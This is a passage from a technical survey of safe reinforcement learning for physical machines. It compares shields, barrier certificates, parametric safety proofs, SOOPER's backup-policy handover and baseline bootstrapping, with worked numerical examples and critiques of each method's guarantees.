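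Brorholt and colleagues attribute this to the order in which the learner discovers routes. It finds a mediocre route early and uses it often, which narrows that route's intervals. Other routes may be safer, but their intervals are still wide, so the robust shield treats them as worse and keeps the learner on the mediocre route. The other plane's movements also take a lot of data to learn, so in this task the shield mostly relied on its fallback, where the 95% requirement doesn't apply.

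As with the k-button machine, an action's intervals narrow only when the learner tries it, and a robust shield blocks the trial as long as a better-known action looks safer. In theory, the estimates converge to the true probabilities if the learner takes every transition often enough, but the shield may prevent this. SageDynX counters the problem by seeking out uncertain states and by assuming smoothness, which lets it learn about them from nearby states.

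Brorholt and colleagues use the random 5% of steps to get the learner past its initial caution. These steps undermine a safety guarantee for π0, but they also made the later policies better. When the researchers restricted them to actions that the shield allowed, the learner stopped trying new actions once it had one acceptable route. That route was good enough in some environments, but in gravity and in antlion, where an ant has to get round a predator to reach its goal, the restriction kept the learner from finding better ones.

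Updating the shield more often did not reliably help either. The table shows the final policy's reward and the share of unsafe episodes for different update intervals, all with the default robust shield. The results for crossroads were the same at every interval.

| Task | Every 250 episodes | Every 500 | Every 1,000 | Every 1,500 | Every 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 14.94; 12.9% | 14.99; 10.5% | 14.89; 8.3% | 14.81; 7.8% | 14.72; 7.0% |
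| Antlion | −10.74; 9.7% | −10.46; 11.0% | 5.27; 4.5% | 6.17; 3.7% | 6.06; 4.0% |
| Sinkholes | 78.71; 5.4% | 84.78; 4.1% | 57.05; 3.6% | 54.40; 3.6% | 57.93; 3.6% |
| Gravity | −2.32; 0.0% | 2.95; 1.9% | 8.27; 3.9% | 11.02; 3.5% | 12.92; 8.2% |

In antlion and gravity, late updates gave much higher rewards, and in aircraft they gave a safer final policy. A likely reason is that they leave the permissive first shield in place for longer, so the learner sees more of the environment before the robust shield restricts it. But sinkholes, where the learner has to avoid holes on the way to several goals, did best with an update every 500 episodes. Brorholt and colleagues found no setting that was best everywhere. The drawback of waiting longer on a real machine is that it runs for 2,000 episodes instead of 250 before any data inform the shield.

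One suggestion is to start with an optimistic shield and tighten it over time. That might well improve the final policy, but it is the opposite of starting with a conservative model and would put the greatest risk at the start. Adaptive shields built on an expert's equations are less affected by this trade-off because they don't have to learn the dynamics from scratch, and some of these shields have recorded no crashes.

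### Fresh data for every enlargement

*Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) assumes more at the start and checks each step more strictly. In a linear Markov decision process, the probability of landing in any region is a weighted sum of known features of the current state and action. Only the weights are unknown. The motion need not be linear. Because all states share the same weights, data from one state provide information about others, as with a Gaussian process.

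The learner needs an initial shield set, which is a safe starting set together with a list of allowed actions for each state in it. Each allowed action must keep the machine in the set at the next step with probability at least 1 − ε. Hashimoto and colleagues assume this set is given, so they also assume the first policy is safe. But the risk accumulates with each step, so with ε = 0.01, the guaranteed chance of staying in the set for 100 steps is only 0.99^100, or about 37%.

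Each enlargement of the set then takes two batches of data. The learner uses the "grow" batch to search for a larger set that appears safe. That one set is tested on a separate "certify" batch, and the shield adopts it only if it passes.

A search that tries many sets tends to pick one that looks safer on the search data than it is, so the second batch checks the choice on fresh data. If 100 unsafe sets each have an independent 1% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 63%. The second batch tests only the chosen set, so the stated confidence applies to it. The same selection bias affects VELM's error band when it is drawn around the data that produced the formula.

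Hashimoto and colleagues tried the shield on a version of the mountain-car task, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. They used two learning algorithms, DQN and SARSA, with 30 runs of each. The shield raised the number of runs without a violation from 9 to 30 with each algorithm. With DQN, the number of runs that reached the goal at least once rose from 23 to 28. With SARSA, it fell from 23 to 20, probably because the car needs a lot of momentum to escape and the shield restrained it near the edges of the safe set.

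These are good results for a small problem with two state variables and three actions. They don't test the guarantee, because the experiment used a hand-tuned confidence margin in place of the theoretical one. The car also starts at rest near the bottom of the valley and can't reach an edge quickly, so the first steps would be fairly safe even without protection.

The certification runs bring back part of the first-policy problem. For the guarantee to hold, the certify batch must come from a fixed policy that does not depend on what the learner has found so far. Hashimoto and colleagues say this policy must not adapt to the current shield, among other things. An engineer therefore can't simply protect the certification runs with the latest, enlarged shield. These runs need a policy that was safe before learning began and that gathers enough data to certify a set larger than the initial one.

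## How can expert knowledge be combined with learned dynamics?

In the SPICE paper, Anderson and colleagues suggested combining partial expert knowledge with learned dynamics as a second way to protect the first policy, π0. The same three researchers had already helped build REVEL, a system in which an expert describes the whole environment in advance. Anderson, Verma and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. REVEL's first policy is provably safe. SPICE removed the handwritten description, which left π0 unprotected.

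### A worst-case model written by hand

REVEL needs a formula that takes a state and an action and returns a set containing every next state the real environment could produce. For the cart, this could be the equations of motion with b equal to 0.8 or more. The expert also writes a simple first shield, such as "brake fully", and proves it safe with an invariant. An invariant is a set of states that includes every starting state and no forbidden ones, and that the machine cannot leave while the shield is in control. For the cart, the states where d is greater than v²/1.6 form an invariant, because v²/1.6 is the longest distance it could need to stop when b is at least 0.8.

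When the neural network proposes an action, REVEL computes every possible next state. If they all lie in the invariant, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the shield acts. If the cart is at 3 metres and moving at 2 m/s, driving on for a tenth of a second leaves it 2.8 metres, which is more than the 2.5 metres it may need to stop. At 2.6 metres, the same action would leave only 2.4, so the shield brakes. As with Fisac and colleagues' override, even a random network would be safe as π0, but in practice REVEL starts with one that imitates the shield.

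REVEL then alternates between two steps. It trains the network by trial and error with the current shield in place, then searches for a new shield that imitates the improved network and has its own safety proof. The shields are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the states into regions and apply a linear rule in each. As in VELM, the verifier therefore has to analyse only the simple controller and not the neural network. On ten control tasks, Anderson and colleagues found that REVEL kept exploration safe in many cases where CPO did not. Its policies also outperformed those from earlier verified methods, whose shields never change.

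But REVEL never revises the worst-case model. If the expert can guarantee only that b is at least 0.25, the cart must allow 8 metres to stop from 2 m/s, even after a thousand recorded stops with b = 1.

### Several models, one of them right

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) uses data to narrow down a finite list of candidate models that experts supply. Each comes with equations, a control rule and a machine-checked proof that the rule keeps the system safe in that model. The learner takes only actions that are safe in every remaining candidate, and drops candidates that its observations contradict.

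Suppose the candidates for the cart's braking deceleration b are 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m/s². At first the cart must allow 4 metres to stop from 2 m/s, because b could be 0.5. Braking for a tenth of a second then reduces its speed by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15 m/s, so with a good enough speedometer that brief braking identifies the right candidate. If b is 1, the cart needs to allow only 2 metres from then on.

Fulton and Platzer prove that every state the learner reaches is safe if one candidate model is accurate and, at every step, some action is safe in all the remaining candidates. This holds because the learner never drops the accurate model. The second condition can fail if, for example, one model has an obstacle moving left and another has it moving right.

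This approach depends on the right model being on the list. If the real b is 0.8, the first use of the brakes contradicts all three candidates and the list becomes empty. Under the algorithm as written, the learner may then take any action, because no model is left in which an action could be unsafe. An engineer would need to add a rule for this case, such as stopping the machine.

One version of the algorithm favours actions that rule out a candidate model. If every state offers, for each false candidate, an action that rules it out and is safe under all the candidates, the chance that a false one remains shrinks to zero. But taking any action that rules out a candidate is not always best. Fulton and Platzer describe a case with three candidates and a single chance to act, where one action tells all three apart and another rules out only one.

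Engineers can lengthen the list by modifying a verified model and its proof together. For example, they can add a noise term, or turn a stationary obstacle into one that moves in a circle and make the controller keep clear of the whole circle. In a simulated cruise-control task, an unknown factor multiplied the car's acceleration and could change between episodes. The learner did not crash in 1,000 episodes, while an earlier method that used a single model had 204 crashes and earned less reward.

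### One proof for a whole family of trains

No finite list can contain every possible value of b. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list with equations with unknown quantities. An expert proves once that the system is safe for any valid bounds on the unknowns, and measurements tighten the bounds while the machine runs.

Their main example is a train that must stop before a fixed point on the track. The policy commands an acceleration u, which can be anything from full braking, −B, to full power, A. The train's actual acceleration is

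a = θu + φ,

where θ is how strongly the train responds to commands and φ is a constant push, such as the pull of a downhill slope. Nobody knows either value exactly, so the shield uses bounds: θ lies between θmin and θmax, and φ is at most φmax. In the worst case, full braking slows the train by θmin × B − φmax, so the distance it needs to stop from speed v is

v²/(2 × (θmin × B − φmax)).

Suppose the train is travelling at 20 m/s and B is 1 m/s². With θmin = 0.5 and φmax = 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate is 0.4 m/s², and the train must allow 500 metres to stop. If measurements improve the bounds to 0.8 and 0.05, the rate rises to 0.75 m/s² and the distance falls to about 267 metres, so the train can keep its speed for about another 233 metres before braking.

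The shield allows a command only if the train could follow it for a whole control cycle and still stop in time. Under the looser bounds, with θmax = 1.2, a command of +1 might accelerate the train at 1.3 m/s². Over a one-second cycle, the train could travel 20.65 metres, reach 21.3 m/s and then need another 567 metres to stop. The shield therefore allows this command only if at least 588 metres remain.

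The proof holds no matter how the policy chooses its commands, so π0 can be an untrained network. But it depends on the expert to supply correct equations, initial bounds that contain the real θ and φ, and a starting position far enough from the stopping point. If the best available bounds were θmin = 0.1 and φmax = 0.1, the guaranteed braking rate would be zero and the proof would not cover any starting distance.

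The rule printed in the paper has a slip: it takes the worst-case acceleration to be θmax × u + φmax for every command. This is right when the train speeds up, but when it brakes, the worst case is the weakest response, θmin. Suppose the bounds are θmin = 0.5, θmax = 1.5 and φmax = 0.1, the train is 510 metres from the stopping point at 20 m/s, and the policy commands gentle braking of −0.2. Under the printed rule, the train would slow by 0.2 m/s in the next second and need just under 510 metres in total, so the rule allows the command. But if θ is really 0.5 and φ is 0.1, the train does not slow down. A second later it has 490 metres left and needs 500. Using the larger of θmin × u and θmax × u fixes the rule. The experiments used other shields, so the slip does not affect their results, but it is a good reason to have a computer check such proofs.

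### Why tighter bounds must not make a safe state unsafe

Changing the shield while the train is moving creates another danger. Suppose the braking rate is between 0.4 and 1.2 m/s², and the shield uses the midpoint, 0.8, as a best guess instead of using a bound. It then allows 250 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so the train seems safe with 300 metres left. If new measurements narrow the range to between 0.4 and 0.6, the midpoint falls to 0.5 and the train needs 400 metres to stop. It now has no safe action left, even though it has obeyed the shield throughout.

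Feng and colleagues rule this out by requiring a proof that tighter bounds can only enlarge the set of safe states. The train meets this requirement because its guaranteed braking rate goes up when θmin rises or φmax falls. The shield also ignores any new bound that is looser than the current one.

### The safety budget

Measurements contain noise, so a bound based on them may be wrong. Suppose the noise in each measurement of the train's acceleration has a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s². To keep the chance of error to one in a million, a bound based on a single measurement needs a margin of 0.48 m/s², which is more than the guaranteed braking rate in the first example. Averaging 100 measurements under the same command reduces the margin to 0.048 m/s².

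Each update of a bound adds a chance of error. Engineers therefore fix a total chance of failure in advance, called the safety budget, and every update uses part of it. When the budget runs out, the bounds stay as they are, but the train can keep learning behind the shield indefinitely without adding to the risk. If the noise follows a bell curve, the budget can be small without making the margin much wider. Reducing the chance of error from one in a million to one in 100 million widens the margin by only 18%.

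The learner can decide when to use the budget and how many measurements to combine, but it must decide without seeing their values. Otherwise it could take many measurements and keep only the most favourable, a selection bias that Hashimoto and colleagues avoided by testing each enlarged set on fresh data. A measurement also can't be reused in a later control cycle, because the train's position by then may depend on its value.

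When the environment changes between episodes, each episode gets its own risk budget. Feng and colleagues set it at one in ten million, so the total risk over 10,000 episodes is at most one in a thousand.

### A slope that varies along the track

The unknown can also be a function. In a second train example, the slope adds an unknown acceleration that depends on the train's position. The expert knows only that this acceleration never exceeds F and changes by at most k per metre of track.

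In one of the simulations the brakes provide 4 m/s², F is 3 m/s² and k is 0.0025 per metre. Based on F alone, the guaranteed braking rate is 1 m/s², and the train needs 450 metres to stop from 30 m/s. If measurements show that the slope adds at most 0.5 m/s² at the train's present position, it can add at most 0.5 + 450 × 0.0025, or about 1.6 m/s², over the next 450 metres. The brakes then achieve at least 2.4 m/s² over that stretch, and the train can stop in about 190 metres. As the train moves on, the local bound loosens by k per metre until new measurements arrive.

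Feng and colleagues prefer such limits to Gaussian processes, whose assumptions they consider almost impossible to check by experiment. Their argument is reasonable for railways, where engineers can survey the track to find F and k. But for a cart on a floor with damp patches, k might be just as hard to justify as a Gaussian process's kernel.

### What the adaptive shields gained

Feng and colleagues tested adaptive shields on four simulated tasks:

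- In Sisyphean Train, a train carries goods up and down the same hill.
- In Versatile Train, the track is different in every episode. One setting has irregular tracks and accurate sensors, and the other has smooth tracks and noisy sensors.
- In Crossing the River, a robot has to find a bridge at night. It can detect the bridge only within 5 metres and with its lamp on.
- In Revisiting ACAS X, which is based on an aircraft collision-avoidance system, a plane has to avoid an intruder that may or may not be following the avoidance rules.

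They compared a learner without a shield, one with an adaptive shield and one whose shield kept its initial bounds. The policy behind the non-adaptive shield also received the improved estimates, so the two shielded learners differed only in how cautious their shields were. The table shows averages over three runs. Neither shielded learner crashed in any task, during training or testing.

| Task | Return, unshielded | Return, adaptive | Return, non-adaptive | Unshielded crashes in training | Unshielded crashes in testing |
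|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sisyphean Train | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 110.7 | 1.3 |
| Versatile Train, irregular tracks | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 102.7 | 0.0 |
| Versatile Train, smooth tracks | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 | 94.3 | 0.7 |
| Crossing the River | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 | 325.7 | 0.7 |
| Revisiting ACAS X | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 | 987.0 | 25.0 |

The returns are more informative than the crash results. The simulators followed the experts' equations and the initial bounds were valid, so the theorem already implied almost no crashes. It did not imply how much reward would be lost to caution. On Sisyphean Train, adapting the bounds recovered about half of the return lost under the fixed shield. It recovered 79% and 89% on Versatile Train, and 95% on ACAS X.

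With the fixed shield, the robot could not cross the River because the initial bounds never let it prove that the bridge was in front of it. It waited through all 50 steps, and the penalty of 0.1 per step gives the return of −5.0. The robot with the adaptive shield learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it had located the bridge. It could gather this information despite its initial caution because it did not have to step into the water.

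The returns also depended on how the bounds were calculated and how often they were updated. Feng and colleagues normally used Hoeffding's inequality for Sisyphean Train. Replacing it with the looser Chebyshev inequality lowered the return from 7.0 to 5.4, slightly below that of the fixed shield. On the irregular tracks, updating the bounds at every step gave 9.6 and updating every 20 steps gave 8.5. On the smooth tracks with noisy sensors, updating every 20 steps did better, with a return of 8.7 compared with 6.4 for updating at every step. The learned method for allocating the budget got 9.1 in both settings.

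On the smooth tracks, the average number of crashes in training fell from 124 with a budget of 0.1 per episode to 0.3 at 0.001 and none at 0.00001. But Sisyphean Train had no crashes even with a budget of 1, which guarantees nothing, so the bounds there must have been very conservative.

The shields for the four tasks required 32 proofs, of which 27 were automatic or needed only trivial help. An experienced user could complete each of the other five in under an hour. Finding initial bounds that are certainly valid for a real train could take much longer.

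### A nominal model with a learned residual

When an expert has roughly correct equations but cannot say what is missing from them, a common solution is to use the equations as a nominal model and learn the residual. Piccinini, Schulze and colleagues (2026) survey such methods in *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning*. They note that physical laws can make up for scarce robot data, but warn that a model tied too closely to those laws may be unable to represent behaviour that departs from them.

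The residual is unknown on the first run, so π0 needs a limit on the residual's size. Fisac and colleagues set such a limit for their drone before it flew. Two systems from 2026 derive the limit from data instead.

*Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system called SafeCARL. Its model is control-affine, which means that for a given state, the next state is a linear function of the action plus a constant. SafeCARL learns a residual of the same form, so the residual can depend on the action. Many earlier methods assumed that it depends only on the state. That assumption fails for weak brakes, because the error they cause grows with how hard the cart brakes. The linear form also cuts the time needed to find a safe action from 2.5 to 0.4 milliseconds on a cart-and-pole task.

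SafeCARL's shield uses a control barrier function h, which is positive in safe states and zero at the edge of danger. An action is acceptable if

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(current state).

With γ = 0.7, as in the experiments, the machine may use up at most 70% of its remaining margin in one step. If h is 0.5 now, h must be at least 0.15 at the next step. A machine that follows this rule can get close to the edge but never cross it.

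The rule depends on the real next state, which the model can only predict. SafeCARL therefore adds an allowance S, so the predicted h must be at least 0.15 + S. It sets S from the sizes of its past prediction errors, using a statistical method called conformal prediction.

Before the first step, there are no past errors and the learned part of the model is zero. SafeCARL takes no initial bound on the residual as an input. At the chosen failure rate of 2%, the standard formula for S needs at least 49 recorded errors to give a finite value. If an engineer starts with S = 0, the shield treats the nominal equations as exact. A prediction of h = 0.15 would pass the check, but if the true value were 0.2 lower, the machine would end up at h = −0.05, which is a forbidden state.

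This gap did little harm in the simulations. For the cart-and-pole task, Zhou and colleagues set the nominal cart mass 50% too high and the nominal pole mass at half its true value. They ran the task 100 times and counted a run as safe only if h stayed positive in every training episode, including the first. SafeCARL was safe in all 100 runs, the same barrier without the allowance was safe in 19, and a learner without any barrier was safe in none. On a simulated drone with a wrong mass and an unmodelled wind, SafeCARL was safe in 98 runs and the other two methods were safe in none.

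The allowance clearly matters once data exist. It is less clear how safe π0 would be elsewhere, because both machines started at rest in the middle of the safe set, where h is highest, and had time to record errors before they came near the edge. The results were also better than the guarantee. If failures were independent, a 2% chance of failure at each step would leave only a 13% chance of completing 100 steps safely.

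### Neural Barriers in the wind

In *Neural Barriers*, Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026) tested a similar idea on a real drone. Their residual is a neural network that learns during flight. In simulation, the controller chooses an action 100 times a second, while the system updates its error margin 10 times a second and retrains the network twice a second.

A drone's motors change its acceleration, which affects its distance from an obstacle only after a delay. Pan and colleagues therefore use a high-order barrier function, which limits the speed of approach as well as the distance. For the cart, one such rule is that its acceleration towards the ledge must be at most

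0.25d − v.

At 6 metres and 2 m/s this gives −0.5, so the cart must brake at 0.5 m/s² or harder. If an unmodelled push could add up to 0.2 m/s² towards the ledge, the cart must brake at 0.7 m/s² to be sure of obeying the rule. With no error margin, it would brake at 0.5 m/s² and might slow at only 0.3 m/s². The cart would not fall at once, but it would need to brake harder later, perhaps harder than its brakes allow.

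Pan and colleagues' algorithm starts with an error margin of zero, so the controller initially relies entirely on the nominal model. In their simulations, the margin covered the true residual less often than intended until the system had about 10 seconds of data. They recommend training the first network on enough data, but the drone has to fly to collect that data before the network is trained.

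In the simulations, a robot tried to follow a path that led through an obstacle while unknown forces acted on it. Neural Barriers kept it out of the forbidden region in all 10 trials of each set-up. With one obstacle and a force that changed direction, a tuned adaptive controller from earlier work was inside the region 42.5% of the time. A robust controller, designed to handle the largest residual estimated from the data, was also safe but stayed much farther away. When the force pulled the robot towards a single obstacle, its average distance from the surface was 1.61 metres, compared with 0.16 metres for Neural Barriers.

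Pan and colleagues got these good results with a weak guarantee. They aimed for a margin that covers the residual only 60% of the time, because a wider one made the robot too cautious at the start. They also approximated the true residual from changes in the measured state. A more rigorous version of the margin avoids this approximation but needs limits on how fast the residual and the robot's state can change. With this version, the average distance rose from 0.16 to 1.10 metres, and from 0.36 to 2.62 metres when the force changed direction, compared with 1.59 metres for the robust controller in the latter case.

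In the real-world test, a 38-gram drone flew figure-eights past two obstacles in a 7.6 m/s wind and had to stay at least a metre from the centre of each obstacle. Pan and colleagues raised the intended coverage to 90% and flew each controller five times. The table shows how often the drone came too close.

| Controller | Share of time too close | Average distance from the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, no learning | 0.06% | 0.27 m |
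| Earlier adaptive controllers | about 53% | 0.06 m |
| Neural Barriers, first network after 4 seconds of data | 1.43% | 0.18 m |
| Neural Barriers, first network after 20 seconds of data | 0.38% | 0.16 m |
| Neural Barriers, trained before the flight | 0.41% | 0.14 m |
| The same, after a second round of training | 1.38% | 0.12 m |

Neural Barriers was far safer than the earlier adaptive controllers and flew closer to the obstacles than the robust controller. But every version broke the distance rule, despite the claim in the paper's abstract of safety "at all time". Waiting for 20 seconds of data instead of 4 reduced the time spent too close from about 2 seconds to half a second in a 150-second flight, and the worst intrusion from roughly 12 centimetres to less than one.

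Before enough data are available, an engineer could set the initial margin to an expert's bound on the residual, then reduce it as data arrive. Pan and colleagues criticise controllers that use a fixed bound of this kind as too conservative, but here the bound would be temporary. The bound would still have to be valid for the wind on the day.

The version trained before the flight avoids the problem differently. Its first network learned from 150 seconds of flight under the robust controller, so the first policy flown in the wind was one the team already had reason to trust.

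## Can a trusted policy take the place of a trusted model?

Any policy that people already trust can serve as π0, as the robust controller did for Pan and colleagues' drone. It can then remain as a backup policy.

A policy can serve as π0 without an environment model. Suppose an operator has driven the cart to its mark 1,000 times without a fall. If the runs are independent and conditions stay the same, engineers can be 95% confident that the chance of a fall is below 0.3% per run, whatever the value of b.

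This record covers only the situations the operator gets into. If the operator never exceeds 1 m/s, the record provides no evidence about taking over at 2 m/s with 1.5 metres left, which a backup policy might have to do. With b = 1 the cart needs 2 metres to stop from that speed, so no operator could stop it in time. Before a learning policy departs from the operator's habits, engineers need a model to predict which situations the operator could still recover from. This may be why Anderson and colleagues counted methods with a user-supplied safe policy among those that require a model.

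### How SOOPER decides when to hand over

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, by a team at ETH Zurich, describes SOOPER, a system that combines a trusted policy with a learned model. As in other constrained Markov decision processes, the expected total cost of an episode must stay within a budget d. Later costs count slightly less than earlier ones.

No program can learn safely from nothing, so the trusted policy has to come from existing knowledge, and the team considers two sources. One is a simulator together with a limit on how far its predictions may be from reality. Engineers train a policy that keeps to the budget in every model within that limit. The other source is offline data, or records collected earlier. Engineers fit a model to the records and train a policy in it, with a penalty for entering situations that the records do not cover.

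Before the learning policy acts, SOOPER estimates what the rest of the episode would cost if the machine took the proposed action and then followed the backup policy to the end. It adds up, over the predicted steps,

cost + λ × uncertainty,

where the uncertainty is the width of the model's error bars at that step. Searching all the possible models for the worst one would take too much computation. If λ is large enough, the penalised estimate is at least as high as the cost in the worst model.

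The learning policy may act only if

(cost so far) + (estimated further cost) < d.

Suppose the budget is 10 and the episode has already cost 6. If the estimated further cost is 3, the total is 9 and the learning policy acts. If the estimate is 4.5, the total is 10.5 and the backup policy takes over. The safety proof assumes that the backup policy then stays in control until the episode ends.

More data can change this decision. Perhaps 2 of the 4.5 is predicted cost and 2.5 is the penalty for uncertainty. If later episodes reduce the penalty to 1, the total falls to 9 and the learning policy may continue from the same point. In the first episode, the uncertainty may be so large that no proposed action passes. The backup policy then controls the whole episode, so π0 is the trusted policy.

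The theory requires a very large λ. Suppose a machine has four state variables and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the error bars extend two standard deviations. If each step has a cost of at most 1 and counts 1% less than the step before, the formula gives a λ of 5,940. An uncertainty of only 0.001 at a single step would then add 5.94 to the estimate, more than half of a budget of 10. In the experiments, larger values of λ kept the cost within the budget more reliably but earned less reward.

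### Practising in the learned model

Between real episodes, the learning policy trains in the learned model. A simulated run ends as soon as the handover rule would have switched control to the backup policy. The learner then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have earned from that point.

Suppose a shortcut earns 20 before the handover and the backup would earn at least 5 afterwards, for a total of 25. The learner prefers a longer route that earns 30 and never triggers a handover. In an experiment without these early endings, the learner got no signal that it was relying on the backup, and its costs stayed high on two tasks.

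The learner also gets a bonus for visiting uncertain states. This helps it find better routes, and it reduces the uncertainty penalty, so that more actions pass the handover rule. Many earlier methods first explore without regard to reward and only then start on the task. SOOPER does both at once, which allows the SOOPER team to bound the reward lost during learning as well as the quality of the final policy. Over N episodes the total loss is of the order

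Γ^(7/2) × √N,

where Γ measures how much the data could reveal about the dynamics. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks to zero only if Γ grows more slowly than the seventh root of N.

### What the safety theorem assumes

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It rests on five assumptions:

- The noise follows a bell curve around zero and is independent from step to step.
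- The dynamics, the reward, the cost and the model's uncertainty all have known Lipschitz constants.
- The dynamics are smooth as measured by a chosen kernel, with a known bound on their roughness.
- The set of possible models contains the real dynamics, at all states and actions and in every episode, with probability at least 1 − δ.
- The backup policy keeps to the budget in every model considered possible at the start. In the real environment its expected further cost, from any state, is no higher than that of the best policy, meaning the one that earns the most reward within the budget.

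The last assumption applies to every state, not just those the backup policy normally visits, so it covers the problem with the cart's operator. But a good record alone cannot show that the assumption holds.

Even when all five hold, the theorem limits only the expected cost, so it permits an occasional wreck if enough other episodes have low cost. The SOOPER paper lists limits on the probability of entering particular states as future work.

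### How noise can push the cost over the budget

The proof also has a gap. Suppose the budget is 10, nothing has been spent, and the learning policy proposes to drive along a ridge. Noise is equally likely to push the machine onto easy ground, where the backup policy would finish at no cost, or into a gully, where every policy incurs a cost of 15. The estimated cost is 7.5, so the rule allows the drive.

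If the machine lands in the gully, the backup policy takes over and the episode costs 15. If it lands on easy ground, it has incurred no cost yet, so the rule lets the learning policy take a shortcut that costs 9. The expected cost of the episode is (15 + 9)/2 = 12, which exceeds the budget even though the model is exact and no policy is safer than the backup.

The proof bounds the cost after a handover by an average over good and bad luck, but handovers tend to follow bad luck. Costs in the lucky episodes would have to stay low to offset those in the unlucky ones, but the rule lets the learning policy incur more cost when it has been lucky. The argument holds without noise, because the outcome then doesn't depend on luck.

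A sound rule would subtract each action's expected extra cost, compared with the backup policy, from the budget and never add it back. Driving along the ridge would use up 7.5 of the budget whatever happened next, leaving 2.5 for shortcuts. The expected cost would then be at most (15 + 2.5)/2 = 8.75.

### A backup that costs more than the best policy

An appendix to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* considers a backup policy that is sometimes more costly than the best policy. Suppose that at some point on the best route the machine has accumulated a cost of 3, and from there the best policy would add 2 while the backup would add 8. The best policy would finish at 5, but the handover rule stops the learner because it adds the backup's 8 to the existing 3, for a total of 11.

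More data cannot lower the 8, because it is the backup's true cost and not a penalty for uncertainty. SOOPER then converges to the best policy among those from which the backup could always take over within the budget. The machine loses reward in this case, but the breach does not in itself make it less safe. Safety is at risk if the backup policy exceeds the budget in the real environment, which could happen if engineers understated the gap between simulator and reality.

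### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The SOOPER team tested the system on five simulated tasks, including a walking humanoid and a race car. They trained each backup policy in a simulator with different dynamics from the test environment. The race car's training simulator, for example, ignored how the tyres interact with the ground. To make the policies cautious, they randomly varied the simulator's parameters and added a penalty wherever the variants predicted different next states.

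SOOPER kept to its budget throughout training on all five tasks. Three other learning methods started from the same policies, and where one of them also kept to the budget, SOOPER earned about as much reward or more. The team repeated each experiment five times and measured cost as the average of 128 runs, so individual runs may have gone over the budget.

In a separate test, the trusted policy was learned from 2 million recorded transitions of a robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. SOOPER again stayed within the budget and improved on this policy. The transitions came from a simulator, so collecting them was harmless.

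The backup policy is also a useful starting point for learning. When the team halved the size of the goal, learners that started from scratch failed to master the task in 200 episodes. Another learner started from the old policy but used a hand-written braking rule as its backup. It kept to the budget but learned more slowly than SOOPER, because braking keeps a robot safe without leading it anywhere new.

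The real-world test used a small remote-controlled race car that made 60 decisions a second and had to get past three tyres to reach a goal. The first policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five repetitions, the car ended up earning about twice the reward it had earned with this policy, and its average cost stayed within the budget throughout. The cost of hitting a tyre grows with the car's kinetic energy, so the car could have touched a tyre gently and still stayed within the budget.

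This is good evidence that a policy from an imperfect simulator can protect a real machine from its first run. But SOOPER's uncertainty estimates came from an ensemble, a group of neural networks whose disagreement serves as the error bar. The theorem requires error bars that contain the real dynamics, which an ensemble does not guarantee.

### What CRABS assumes when it reports zero violations

In *Learning Barrier Certificates*, Luo and Ma (2021) report that their system, CRABS, had no safety violations during training. CRABS uses no offline data or prior knowledge of the dynamics, but it needs an initial safe policy, which may earn almost no reward. It collects its first data before it has trained a model or a certificate, so at that stage safety depends on the supplied policy.

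After that, CRABS learns a barrier certificate, a function h chosen so that the states where h is at least zero form an invariant, like the one an expert writes by hand for REVEL. The formula for h ensures that this set includes the starting state and no forbidden ones. To make sure the policy cannot leave the set, CRABS searches for states in it from which at least one network in an ensemble of learned models predicts that the policy would leave, and trains h on those states. The certificate is valid only if the models' predictions cover the real outcome. To explore, CRABS generates random variations of the current policy's action and uses one only if the models predict that the machine will stay in the set. Otherwise it uses the current policy's action.

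Luo and Ma ran four tasks four times each. Each task involved controlling a pole, and in two of them the pole stood on a moving cart. In the Move task, the cart earned more reward the farther it went from the centre, but the pole had to stay within about 11 degrees of vertical. CRABS had no violations in any run, while the other methods had many.

Two of those other methods, SAC and CPO, also started from a safe policy. A safe π0 protects the machine only until the learner changes the policy, so the certificate was essential. The source of the certificate also mattered, since CRABS earned little reward and had many violations when it used one that Luo and Ma wrote by hand.

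Luo and Ma recorded zero safety violations during training in their experiments, but they state that they do not aim for a formal proof of safety, because no one can guarantee a bound on the neural networks' worst-case errors. The simulated machines had no noise and only two to four state variables.

### Doing at least as well as the old policy

Many organisations already have a policy in service and a log of what it did. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) describes how to train a new policy from such a log without further contact with the environment. The method copies the old policy, called the baseline, wherever the data leave too much uncertainty, and looks for improvements elsewhere.

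Suppose the log has thousands of records of the cart braking 8 metres from the ledge, hundreds at 7 metres and two at 3 metres. The new policy can switch from 8 metres to 7 if the records show that this earns more reward. It cannot brake at 3 metres more often than the baseline did, however well those two runs went.

Later versions relax parts of this method. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) replaces the strict division into certain and uncertain actions with a limit on change that tightens as uncertainty grows. In dialogue systems, drug tests and crop management, people often supervised the data collection without writing down their policy. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes, 2019) estimates that policy from the data. It proves guarantees relative to the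 true baseline and reports little loss of performance compared with knowing it.

In these titles, "safe" means that the new policy is very likely to earn at least about as much reward as the old one. This guarantee is weaker than SOOPER's because it sets no limit on harm. Suppose a fall subtracts 100 from the reward. An old policy that earns 8 per run before penalties and falls in 1% of runs averages 7. A new one that earns 11 before penalties and falls in 3% of runs averages 8, so it counts as a safe improvement even though the cart falls three times as often.

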